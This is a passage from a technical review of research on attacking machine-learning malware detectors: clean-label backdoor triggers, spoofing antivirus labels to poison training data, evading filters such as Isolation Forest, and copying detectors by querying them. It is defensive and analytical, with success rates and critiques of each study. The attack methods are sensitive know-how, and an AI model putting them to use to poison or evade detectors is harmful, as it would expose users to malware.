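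The attack can fail because learning this rule may barely improve the model's accuracy. Most harmless programs already look harmless, so the model labels them correctly without the trigger. Severi and colleagues explain the outcome in terms of density. The planted files form a dense patch in feature space, where they and the ordinary files around them both influence the model's decision. The planted files are more likely to prevail if there are many of them, if few other files have similar values, or if the model's predictions in that region were already uncertain.

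Severi and colleagues used SHAP to find such regions. SHAP divides a model's score for a file among the file's features, showing which features matter most and whether a given value pushes the score toward malicious or harmless. One version of the attack combines influential features with values that few other training files have. A stealthier version uses values that already occur together in real harmless programs. This makes the planted files look ordinary, but many more unpoisoned files share those values, which weakens the planted files' effect on the model.

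### From 97% to 44%

In the best-known result from this work, poisoning 1% of the training data made the attack succeed more than 97% of the time. The training data were the 600,000 labelled files in EMBER's first edition, so 1% means 6,000 planted files, or 2% of the harmless ones. The trigger used 8 of the 2,351 features, and the target was the same kind of model as EMBER's standard one. The success rate covers only malware that an unpoisoned model would catch. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

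That attacker could change any feature at will, so Severi and colleagues repeated the experiment more realistically, with only the 17 features that they could alter in a Windows file without breaking it. With the same 6,000 files, the strongest attack on EMBER's model succeeded about 44% of the time and the stealthy one about 17%. These lower figures are the better guide to what an outsider could have done, though a 44% success rate would still be useful to a criminal who sends out thousands of files.

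Severi and colleagues also built a tool that writes the trigger into programs and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files for each of two models. The tool failed on some files, usually because they were already larger than the trigger required. All the altered harmless programs kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked. The researchers estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malware. An attacker who writes new malware could design it around the trigger.

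He and colleagues list this as an attack with perfect knowledge, which is true of the main experiment but not of all the variants. An attacker with a fifth of the training data did about as well as one with all of it. A trigger computed on a neural network also worked against EMBER's tree model, cutting its accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points at 1% poisoning. All the variants assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses. The method also worked on other formats, where poisoning 1.5% of a PDF collection left a detector with 21% accuracy on triggered malware, and 2% poisoning left Drebin's model with 43%. Researchers have since tried clean-label poisoning on programs that detect data drift, as in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026).

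Severi and colleagues tested three filters that look for planted files before training. Isolation Forest, the most successful, repeatedly divides the data at random and flags files that end up alone after few divisions. Against the rare-value trigger on EMBER's model, it removed all 6,000 planted files, along with 11,184 of roughly 300,000 harmless ones. Against the stealthy trigger, it found 204 of the 6,000, and the attack worked almost as well as before. A clustering filter discarded about 100,000 harmless files in each test on EMBER's model and still missed more than a third of the planted ones.

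Isolation Forest succeeded only after Severi and colleagues reduced the data to the 32 most important features. On the full feature set, it found about 1% of the planted files. The defender therefore has to guess correctly that the attacker will use important features, a reasonable guess because the attack depends on them.

### A backdoor for one family of malware

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's work but their own, so they don't need a trigger that works for any malware. The paper's trigger is meant to work only in combination with traits that a malware author's own programs already share, much as two jigsaw pieces fit together. A backdoor with such a narrow effect should leave fewer traces in the model.

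Let m be the trigger. The attacker looks for the m that minimizes

λ₁ℓ_T + λ₂ℓ_R + λ₃ℓ_B + λ₄‖m‖₁.

Here ℓ_T penalizes the trigger for failing to make the attacker's own malware look harmless, ℓ_R penalizes it for also hiding other people's malware, and ℓ_B penalizes it for making harmless apps look malicious. The last term counts the features in the trigger to keep it small. The weights λ set the priorities, and Yang and colleagues gave the attacker's own malware five times the weight of the rest.

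The best trigger depends on the poisoned model, which itself depends on the trigger, so this is the two-level problem again. Yang and colleagues approximate a solution by improving the trigger against a local model, retraining that model with the new trigger, and repeating both steps. The attacker then discards the local model and plants harmless apps that carry the finished trigger.

The test used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malware. Poisoned apps made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. In ten malware families, between 74% and 98% of the apps carrying the trigger passed as harmless. The trigger for the Leadbolt family hid 92.7% of that family and 8.7% of other malware. The trigger for Cussul was much less selective, hiding 91.6% of that family and 66.3% of other malware, apparently because Cussul apps resemble other malware too closely. The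 detector's performance on ordinary apps hardly changed.

For some families, the attacker needs more of the training data. With only 10% of it, the success rate for the family Tencentprotect dropped from 95.4% to 49.4%, but with 20% it was 90.6%. For the family Mobisec, 10% was enough for a 95% success rate. Yang and colleagues also restricted the trigger to features they could add using working code from harmless apps, and took the side effects of that code into account. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Under these restrictions, the success rate was 79% to 93% in the three families they tried, so realistic limits reduced the attack's success much less in this study than in the Windows experiments.

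The main evidence that Jigsaw Puzzle is stealthy comes from tests against MNTD, a method that inspects trained models for backdoors. The defender trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Yang and colleagues report MNTD's performance as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. MNTD reached 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor in the same Android data, but only 0.51 to 0.56 against Jigsaw Puzzle.

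MNTD was not designed to detect selective backdoors, and Yang and colleagues did not build a defense against them. A defender could search for a backdoor one malware family at a time, but Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups. They divided the apps into training and test sets at random rather than by date, so that changes in malware over time would not affect the results. The experiment therefore does not show how long such a backdoor would remain useful.

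### The values in the trigger

Severi's experiments left open how much the attack depends on the trigger's exact values. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* by keeping the trigger's features fixed and comparing eight ways of choosing their values. They used a fifth of the labelled training files from EMBER's 2018 edition (120,000 files) and a fifth of those for 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024 (208,000 files). The triggers used 17 features in the first dataset and 19 in the second. The poisoning rate was 1%, but they do not say whether this is a share of all training files (1,200 in the first dataset) or only of the harmless ones (600).

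When Utomo and colleagues planted a trigger made of rare values in randomly chosen harmless files, the attack succeeded 77.7% of the time on EMBER 2018 and 15.7% on EMBER2024. When they planted it in harmless files that resembled malware, the rates rose to 97.9% and 99.1%. The likely reason is that malware-like files are harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary ones, so the model relies more on the trigger to classify them.

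The following table sets success beside the share of planted files that Isolation Forest found. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Trigger values | Files that carry the poison | Success, EMBER 2018 | Found by filter | Success, EMBER2024 | Found by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Random | 77.7% | 100% | 15.7% | 100% |
| Rare | Malware-like | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Near the top of each feature's usual range | Malware-like | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
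| Little influence on the score, seen together in real files | Malware-like | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Typical of harmless files, seen together (Severi's stealthy method) | Malware-like | 86.9% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

Isolation Forest found every file planted by the rare-value attack, whichever carriers the attacker used, so the attack is impressive only if the developer doesn't filter the data. The attacks in the last three rows are more worrying for a defender, because most of the poison would reach the training program. With better carriers, Severi's stealthy method succeeded 87% of the time on the 2018 data, and the filter found none of the planted files. The method had seemed rather weak in 2020, when it succeeded about 17% of the time on EMBER's model.

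Utomo and colleagues did not retrain the detector after filtering, so the table does not show how often an attack succeeds once some of the planted files are removed. If the filter finds 10% of them, the attack probably keeps most of its effect. The standard deviation across the three runs was about 19 percentage points for the 79.3% figure and almost 18 for the 72.3% figure, so the ranking of the stealthier methods is uncertain.

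Two other filters gave broadly similar results. Clustering found 64% to 77% of the files with the two most conspicuous kinds of trigger, but only 27% to 44% of the files in the third and fourth rows. A method that looks for a shared direction in the data found 59% to 98% of the first group and less than 10% of the second.

Utomo and colleagues overwrote stored feature values rather than altering real programs, and they chose the trigger with a model trained on the victim's own clean data. They changed only features that earlier work considered changeable, but an outsider would still have to find harmless programs that look like malware and still work after the trigger is added. Severi's tool failed on many ordinary programs, and nobody knows whether malware-like ones would be easier or harder to alter. The study is strong evidence that a success rate is misleading without a detection rate,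 but weaker evidence that an outsider could reach 99%.

### When malware gets the wrong label

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, altered real files. They simulated a company that keeps adding new files to its training data. Their attacker has a separate model, trained on public data, and adds parts of harmless programs to malware until that model classifies it as harmless. The added parts are either entries in the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses, or whole sections of a file.

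The planted files are malware, and they did damage only when they entered the training data labelled harmless. Performance stayed stable when they were labelled correctly, so this is not clean-label poisoning. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) is about how an attacker might get antivirus engines to supply such wrong labels.

The main result is a drop in recall from 94.7% to 86.0% at a poisoning rate of 2.85%. The other measurements make it look rather different:

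| Additions to the planted malware | Poisoning rate | Recall | False-positive rate | ROC AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.20% | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
| 2 imports, 2 sections | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.12% | 0.9927 | 0.678 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.08% | 0.9927 | 0.674 |
| 8 imports, 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.00% | 0.9922 | 0.700 |
| 5 imports, 5 sections | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.92% | 0.9924 | 0.701 |
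| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.92% | 0.9918 | 0.794 |

ROC AUC, which Yang and colleagues used for MNTD, is here the probability that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. It depends only on how the detector ranks files, not on the threshold the developer sets. In the worst case, it fell by just 0.0004. The poisoned detector still ranked malware above harmless software almost as well as before, but its threshold was much higher, so it flagged fewer files of both kinds. Per 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, it missed about 87 more pieces of malware and raised about 23 fewer false alarms.

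Most of the lost recall, and possibly nearly all of it, could be due to the threshold. Going down the rows of the table, recall and the false-positive rate fall together, and recall drops more steeply as the false-positive rate nears zero. An unpoisoned detector would behave the same way if its threshold were steadily raised. Dolejš and colleagues do not report the clean model's recall at a false-positive rate of 0.92%, which would show how much of the loss comes from the threshold. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it could still hide some real damage at the low false-positive rates that matter to a vendor.

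The wrong labels may themselves have pushed the threshold up. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If 2.85% of a balanced training set is malware labelled harmless, about one in 18 of the files labelled harmless is malware. When the detector correctly gives those files high scores, they count as false alarms, and a developer who sets the threshold on the same data has to raise it to stay within 0.5%. This would also explain why the smallest changes did the most harm. Malware with two extra imports still looks enough like malware to get high scores, whereas a model can more easily learn to recognize heavily altered files as a separate group. Dolejš and colleagues suggest instead that slightly altered files lie closer to the detector's decision boundary.

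Whatever the cause, customers of such a product would be exposed to more malware. If the cause is the threshold, the developer could fix the problem fairly easily by setting the threshold on a small collection of files with carefully checked labels, without having to find the poisoned files or retrain the model.

Altering the malware also seems to have mattered little. Adding two imports made the attacker's model miss only another 2.9% of the malicious files, out of 32.6% missed in all, so roughly nine in ten of the missed files would have passed unaltered. The harm probably came mostly from ordinary malware with the wrong label. The experiment used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, and Dolejš and colleagues call it preliminary.

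The defense by Dolejš and colleagues uses three models, which examine each new file's byte statistics, its text and libraries, and its structure. A file enters the training data only if all three agree. This removed 95.6% of the planted files with eight imports and eight sections and kept 84.5% of the clean data. But that attack had lowered recall by only 1.6 percentage points. They give no matching removal rate for the two-import attack, which harmed the detector more and changed the files much less.

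Losing 15.5% of unpoisoned files is a serious drawback, and whether it is acceptable depends on how common poisoned files are. Suppose 10,000 files arrive and 500 are poisoned. The filter removes 478 of those and about 1,470 unpoisoned ones, or three unpoisoned files for every poisoned one. If only ten files are poisoned, it removes more than 160 unpoisoned files for each poisoned one. Dolejš and colleagues quote an estimate of 560,000 new malware files a day. At that volume, about 87,000 unpoisoned files would need to be rechecked each day. The rejected files are also likely to include unfamiliar software, because the three models would disagree about it most often, and a detector needs such files to keep up with change.

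### Filters that the 2025 review left out

Several defenses that process the dataset to protect a learned malware detector already existed by 2025, although He and colleagues wrote that year that there were none. Utomo and colleagues cite a 2022 conference paper by Ho and colleagues on removing clean-label poison from malware training data, and a 2023 paper by Reddy and colleagues that improves on an earlier filter called nested training. Nested training fits many models to different parts of the data and uses their predictions to find suspicious files. It takes a lot of computation and makes the final detector less accurate.

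The same is true of the 2023 method by Qi and colleagues, which He's own review describes. It trains a model on the suspect data and a small set of randomly labeled clean files. The random labels destroy what the model has learned about ordinary files but leave the link between the trigger and its label intact. Files whose given labels the model still predicts are therefore probably poisoned. The method worked against Severi's Windows attack, but it requires files that the developer knows are clean.

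Trusted data is expensive in this field, because an expert may have to analyze each file. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) measured how much another defense depends on it. That defense makes a neural network unlearn the trigger and then retrains the network on trusted data. In a test on botnet traffic, trusted data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%.

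Their own filter needs no trusted files. It keeps only the most important features, 16 of about 2,300 for EMBER, and groups the files labelled harmless by similarity. It assumes that the largest group is clean and trains a model on that group and all the malware. It then repeatedly adds the groups that the model classifies most easily and retrains. Planted files should end up among the last groups, because a model that has not learned the trigger does not associate it with the harmless label. The developer can discard the last 20% of groups or overwrite the most important features of their files with values from clean files.

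Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues tested the filter on network traffic and on 60,000 EMBER files. In the network tests with the most direct trigger, discarding the suspicious groups cut attack success to between 0% and 6.5%. Overwriting their features left attack success as high as 11% but generally kept the detector more accurate on clean data. More poison got past the filter when the trigger was stealthier, but that attack was also weaker.

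The claim by He was therefore wrong as written, but it is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that no published filter has been shown to stop the stealthy triggers that Utomo and colleagues planted in malware-like files. The 2024 filter might do well against them, because a clean model would classify those files as malicious and place them among the last groups. But it would treat genuinely harmless programs that resemble malware the same way, and discarding those would remove the examples that train a detector not to raise false alarms on them.

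## Experiments that poison the labels taken from antivirus engines

The malware that Dolejš and colleagues planted did damage only when it was labelled harmless in the training data. An outsider who cannot change a developer's labels directly may be able to change them through the antivirus engines that supply them.

### From many verdicts to one label

Let v(z) be the number of engines that flag file z. The usual rule labels the file malicious if v(z) is at least some threshold t. Many datasets also require that no engine at all flags a harmless file, and they discard everything in between. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, used this version for a collection of about a million Android apps:

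- malicious if v(z) ≥ 4
- harmless if v(z) = 0
- discarded if v(z) is 1, 2 or 3.

Researchers have never agreed on a value for t, the number of engines that must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty of them labeled a file malicious if a single engine flagged it, nine set t between two and four, 15 set it at five or more, and four required at least half of the engines. In 104 of the papers, the researchers collected the verdicts once and never checked them again.

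A few changed verdicts can flip a label. Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, examined 100 apps from 2019 by hand and found ten malicious ones. On September 27, 2019, six engines flagged one of the ten. By November 8, VirusTotal had dropped four of those engines from the app's report and a fifth had changed its verdict, leaving one. With t = 4, the app was labelled malicious in September and harmless in November, though it had not changed. With t = 1 it stayed malicious, and under the LAMDA rule it would have dropped out of the dataset. Over the same six weeks, the rule t = 4 went from labelling eight of the ten malicious apps correctly to labelling six. One of the two it had already missed in September had no detections on either date, so every threshold would have labelled it harmless.

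When the threshold is low, one unusual engine can determine an app's label. Salem found an engine that flagged any app made with a particular programming tool for beginners. But raising the threshold excludes malware. Haque and colleagues calculated that raising it from 4 engines to 5 would remove 12% of the malware in their collection, and raising it to 10 would remove 58%.

### How much verdicts change

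Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 new Windows files every day for more than a year, starting in August 2018. More than half of the changes in verdict reversed the next day. In about 15% of cases, an engine changed its verdict while reporting the same version and update date as the day before. Only 9.4% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine from day 50 until the end of the study. Zhu and colleagues concluded that labels are more stable when a file counts as malicious only if a threshold number of engines flag it. One engine's change then affects the label only if it carries the count across the threshold.

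The 2025 LAMDA data cover a longer period. Haque and colleagues compared the stored detection counts of 369,906 malicious apps with newer ones. In total across their yearly figures, 53% of the apps had gained detections, 30% had the same number, 16% had lost some and 0.8% had lost all of them. Losses were more common among apps from 2017, of which 5.2% no longer had any detections and almost a quarter had lost more than half.

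Labels also change from harmless to malicious. *Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) describes an adware app that an earlier dataset had released as harmless. No engine flagged it in 2013, 17 did in 2018, and 10 did in April 2019. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that at least five unrelated engines flagged on a rescan 30 or more days later. A developer who trained a detector on the initial verdicts would have labeled all of these files harmless.

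Joyce and colleagues specify unrelated engines because some verdicts are copies of others. In *MalDICT* (2023), Joyce, Raff and colleagues found 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree. A pattern that changes the verdict of a widely licensed engine could therefore change several votes at once.

### Patterns that engines catch and detectors barely register

These changes all happened without an attacker, but label spoofing causes such changes deliberately. It works because antivirus engines and learned detectors respond to different things. A signature can match a short run of bytes anywhere in a file, while a learned detector usually works from a summary of the whole file. Changing one byte in a million-byte file moves two of the 256 byte-value frequencies that EMBER records by one millionth each. Drebin reads only an app's manifest and code, so changing the app's images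 or other resources does not affect the features.

The attacker therefore looks for an altered file z′ that gets a different label from the original z but has nearly the same features, φ(z′) ≈ φ(z). When a developer trains on several such files, the detector learns the wrong label for the region of feature space around z and misclassifies the unaltered original, without needing a trigger. A clean-label backdoor instead uses correctly labeled files containing a pattern that the detector has to learn.

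### Harmless apps with a malicious label

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Android with a method called AndroVenom. The researchers added a small file that engines already detected as malicious to harmless apps from the Google Play store, placing it in a part of the app that common feature extractors ignore. This did not change how the apps behaved. An engine that flags such an app is arguably right, since the app does contain a known malicious file, but a dataset builder is mistaken to treat the verdict as a judgment of what the app does.

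Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections out of 62. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. The difference is convincing evidence that the added file caused the detections. They then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack, because further uploads could have polluted other people's datasets.

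The simulation used a collection of about 41,000 apps and labeled randomly chosen harmless ones as malicious. Three of the five detectors used Drebin's features. The other two used MaMaDroid, which describes the order in which an app makes system calls, and MalScan, which describes how an app's functions call one another. The poisoning rates below are shares of all the training data, so 1% means 328 apps, or about 2% of the harmless ones.

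| Detector | Recall at 0.1% false positives, unpoisoned | With 1% poisoned | Recall at 1% false positives, unpoisoned | With 1% poisoned | With 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 60.1% | 56.9% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% |
| MaMaDroid, decision trees | 60.0% | 56.4% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
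| MalScan, decision trees | 67.8% | 66.0% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 86.4% |

Lan and colleagues write in their introduction that poisoning 1% of the training set can degrade performance by 15% at low false-positive rates, but these results don't contain that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the losses range from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, and these estimates are uncertain. The test set had only about 4,150 harmless apps, so a 0.1% rate allows about four false alarms and the threshold depends on a handful of apps. Even without poisoning, the neural network's recall had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across ten random splits of the data.

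The measurements at a false-positive rate of 1% are steadier, and the same poisoning lowered them by at most two points. Poisoning 10% seriously harmed two of the five detectors. Because Lan and colleagues compared detectors at equal false-positive rates, a higher threshold cannot explain these losses, though it might explain those in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues.

A second attack targeted one harmless app, TikTok. Lan and colleagues added five near-copies labelled as malware to a training set of about 33,000 apps, a poisoning rate of 0.015%. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, four of the five detectors then flagged the genuine TikTok app every time, and the fifth, a neural network, flagged it 80% of the time. Five files can be enough because the copies have almost the same features as the target. If little else in the training data resembles the target, a model can fit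 the false labels with almost no loss of accuracy on other apps.

At the stricter threshold, set for 0.1% false positives, five copies succeeded 90% of the time against the MaMaDroid detector and 80% against MalScan. They never succeeded against Drebin's decision trees, where the attack needed 50 copies to succeed half the time. The linear Drebin model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies. Lan and colleagues targeted only TikTok, and the copies were altered feature values, not working apps. The experiment shows that false malware labels in training data can make a detector flag an app whose developer did nothing wrong, but five files may not be enough for other apps or for a product with a strict threshold.

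### Changing labels in both directions

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Jieshuai Yang, Zhi Wang and colleagues present Bi-Iocane, a method that works on Windows programs and does not need a part of the file that the detector ignores. It finds small byte patterns on which an engine's verdict depends. Disrupting these patterns can make malware look harmless to the engine, and adding them can make a harmless program look malicious. The researchers altered fewer than one byte in 10,000, on average, to change a malware verdict at one engine.

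The main experiment ran 13 engines on the researchers' own machines. Depending on the engine, the researchers turned malicious verdicts into harmless ones for 83% to 99% of the malware. They also turned harmless verdicts into malicious ones on ten of the engines, with an average success rate of 86%. They then combined the 13 verdicts with the threshold t = 1, so malware is labeled harmless only if all 13 engines miss it, while a harmless program is labeled malicious if even one engine flags it.

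The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs for which the label change had worked, so the later results describe what happens once an attacker has obtained the wrong labels. If the engines' mistakes were unrelated, only about 28% of malware would get past all 13 engines, though the true share may well be higher because engines share technology.

For each target, the researchers planted between five and 100 slightly different copies and trained eight detectors on inputs ranging from byte statistics to images made from the file. The table gives average success across the eight.

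| Copies per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 | Malware passed as harmless | Harmless programs flagged | All targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.08% |

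The models that produced the 92.08% result had 3.7% of their training data poisoned. The paper's summary instead gives the poisoning rate for one target, 0.06%, which is a fair figure for an attacker with a single target. In separate tests with one piece of ransomware and one harmless program, 100 copies were enough to fool all eight detectors. Performance on ordinary files barely changed.

Six existing defenses had little effect. Five of them removed the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious, and the sixth trained separate models on different parts of the data and combined their answers. With the strongest defense, the detectors still misclassified 82.14% of the targets. These defenses mostly search for files that stand out, and a slightly altered copy of an ordinary program does not stand out. None of them searches for near-copies, although 100 versions of one program seem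 to be the attack's most obvious weakness. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test duplicate filters, source checks or later rescans.

They also submitted the 60 altered programs to VirusTotal. Average detections for the harmless programs rose from zero to 25.9, far above the usual thresholds. Average detections for the malware fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so a dataset builder using a threshold of four, five or ten would still have labelled the average sample correctly. Of the common rules, only one that requires detection by half of the roughly 70 engines would have failed. The researchers suggest that the method could be extended to more engines, but they are extrapolating from 13. So far, the evidence from a working aggregation service indicates that the method can get harmless software labelled as malware, but not that it can hide malware.

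### Would a dataset builder keep these files?

Neither study placed a file in anyone else's training set. EMBER2024 is a useful test case because Joyce and colleagues documented how they chose its files.

Malware disguised as harmless would have had little chance of being labelled harmless, because a file needed zero detections after a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Many Android researchers have a further safeguard because they take harmless apps from Google Play and use VirusTotal mainly as a source of malware.

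A false malicious label on a harmless file would have been more likely to survive. EMBER2024 required five detections from unrelated engines, and the altered programs averaged 13 and 25.9 detections in the two studies. Some of the engines that flagged them are probably related, and neither study reports how many independent detections remained, but the programs would often have met the threshold.

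Joyce and colleagues then discarded any file that closely resembled one they had already chosen from the same week. This would probably have removed most of a batch of 100 copies uploaded together. An attacker could get around it by spreading the copies across the 52 weeks the training set covers, since files from different weeks were not compared.

Random sampling would have removed many more of an attacker's files. Joyce and colleagues drew files until they had 25,250 malicious ones for each week. If the estimate of 560,000 new malware files a day is right and all of them reach VirusTotal, a given file had about a 0.6% chance of selection. An attacker would have needed roughly 800 uploads to get five files into the dataset, and more to allow for the duplicate filter. This would hinder an attacker, but not much if they could automate the uploads.

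It is unclear how well this describes companies. Lan and colleagues target anyone who trains a detector on VirusTotal's combined verdicts, and they do not assume that antivirus vendors retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions. Some companies use those verdicts. In *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry*, practitioners report that changes in VirusTotal results made their malware family labels inconsistent over time.

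### What defenses cost

The simplest defense is to wait. Joyce and colleagues queried VirusTotal again at least 90 days after each file's first submission, which gives vendors time to correct honest mistakes. Waiting probably helps less against AndroVenom, because the known malicious file is still inside the app three months later and vendors have no obvious reason to change the verdict. Malware may also go undetected for much longer than 90 days. Salem followed a malicious version of an open-source mail app for about three years, and no engine flagged it in that time.

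Waiting also means training on older files, which is a handicap when malware changes quickly. It can distort evaluations too. In *Back to the Future*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) point out that a detector trained on labels collected after the test files appeared benefits from knowledge that nobody had at the time. They therefore require both the training files and their labels to predate the test files.

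Request limits also constrain rescanning. Salem's academic license allowed 20,000 requests a day, so rescanning a million files would have taken 50 days. *RawMal-TF* (2025) abandoned VirusTotal labelling for its dataset because of the limits on the public interface.

Raising the threshold would be a poor remedy. A developer would have to require at least 14 detections to exclude the average AndroVenom app, and a threshold of 13 already removes 70% of the malware in the LAMDA collection. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner propose replacing the fixed threshold with a model that learns from reliably labelled apps which engines are dependable. Its labels were more accurate and were less affected when VirusTotal changed its engines. However, the method needs a supply of reliably labelled apps, and an attacker who discovered which engines the model relied on might have fewer verdicts to change.

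Checking where a file came from would help in some cases. An altered Android app loses its original developer's digital signature, so Lan and colleagues suggest that vendors keep a list of genuine signatures. A vendor could then avoid flagging the real TikTok, whatever the model's score. This would not clean the training data, because criminals also repackage popular apps with real malware, and it would not protect small developers missing from the list. A stricter policy would accept files only from trusted collections, but it would exclude uploads from strangers, which are a major source of new malware. A narrow set of trusted harmless files may also be why the Adobe Malware Classifier flagged so much ordinary software.

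Developers can also look for labels that conflict with those of similar files. Lan and colleagues tested such a filter against 100 copies of TikTok. With the MalScan detector at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, but recall fell from 62.6% to 15.2%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded every time. The planted copies are one another's nearest neighbors, so their false labels appear to match those of similar files. The filter might do better against five copies if it compared each file with 11 neighbors, because the copies would be a minority of those neighbors, but Lan and colleagues did not report that test.

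*Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that a leading method for correcting labels automatically handles random errors well but does worse on the errors that arise when engines miss new malware. Spoofed labels are not random either, since the attacker chooses which files get them.

Independent analysis deals with the cause more directly, by checking what a file does without relying on the engines, but it is slow. *MARS* (2026) describes a system in which language models make claims about a file and fixed rules turn the claims into a verdict. Analyses that included a record of the running program took a median of 174 to 233 seconds per file. To analyze 560,000 files a day, a company would need to keep about 1,100 to 1,500 such analyses running around the clock. The verdicts also varied, with 37% to 93% of files receiving the same verdict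 in all ten runs, depending on the model, platform and method.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends reserving these checks for doubtful files, for example when engines disagree, the file is near the threshold or its label changes abruptly. An AndroVenom app flagged by 13 of 62 engines would count as a disagreement, and so would most real Android malware, since 58% of the malicious apps in LAMDA had fewer than ten detections.

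## Experiments that copy a detector by querying it

In model extraction, an attacker submits files to an antivirus engine and uses its verdicts as labels to train a surrogate, a copy of the engine. A malware author can test new files on the surrogate without the vendor seeing them, and a dishonest competitor could sell it.

The competitor wants a copy that detects malware as well as the original does, a goal that Rigaki (2025) calls task accuracy in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*. The malware author instead wants fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same verdicts as the original, even when the original is wrong. Those mistakes are the most valuable part for the malware author, who hopes to make malware that the product wrongly passes.

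### How the copying works

The best-known experiments of this kind are by Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*. Their attacker learns only whether the detector flags a file, since antivirus products don't normally reveal a score. Attacks on publicly available models were limited to 25,000 queries. The researchers used 5,000 on files for checking the surrogate (their copy of the detector) and 2,500 on its first training set, then divided the rest over ten rounds. After each round, the surrogate scored the files they had not yet sent, and they chose the next 1,750 from those it was least sure about.

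Choosing the queries that the surrogate classifies with the least confidence is a form of active learning. Machine-learning researchers normally use active learning to save human experts time labelling data, but here the target detector provides the labels. A surrogate made of decision trees agreed with EMBER's 2018 model on 90.8% of the test files when the queries were random, and on 97.3% when they were the files it classified with the least confidence. With verdicts for all 200,000 files in the pool, agreement was only 95.9%.

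Agreement is the usual measure of fidelity. If f is the target and g the surrogate, then

agreement(f, g) = (number of test files x with f(x) = g(x)) / (number of test files).

### What high agreement can hide

Suppose a test set has 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious files. The target and the copy both classify 9,500 obvious ones correctly. The other 500 lie close to the target's decision boundary, and there the copy matches the target half the time, which is no better than chance. Agreement is still (9,500 + 250) / 10,000 = 97.5%. But the copy is useless to a malware author who wants to know whether a small change will get a file past the product, because that question concerns files like those 500.

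Average agreement can also stay high when the copy raises many more false alarms than the target. If the target flags 5 of the 5,000 harmless files and the copy flags the same 5 plus 50 others, agreement falls by only half a percentage point, but the copy's false-positive rate is 1.1%, eleven times the target's. Rigaki and Garcia therefore set each copy's threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate, usually 1% or lower, before measuring agreement.

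That threshold has to be set on data that suits the model. EMBER's threshold of 0.871 kept false positives below 0.1% on the 2017 files, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* warns that this may not hold for the 2018 model. It probably doesn't, since Rigaki and Garcia found that a threshold of 0.834 gave the 2018 model a false positive rate of 1%.

Accurate detectors also agree with each other whether or not one is a copy. With only two possible verdicts, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the target misclassifies a share e of the test files, the copy misclassifies a share c, and both misclassify a share b, then

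disagreement = e + c − 2b.

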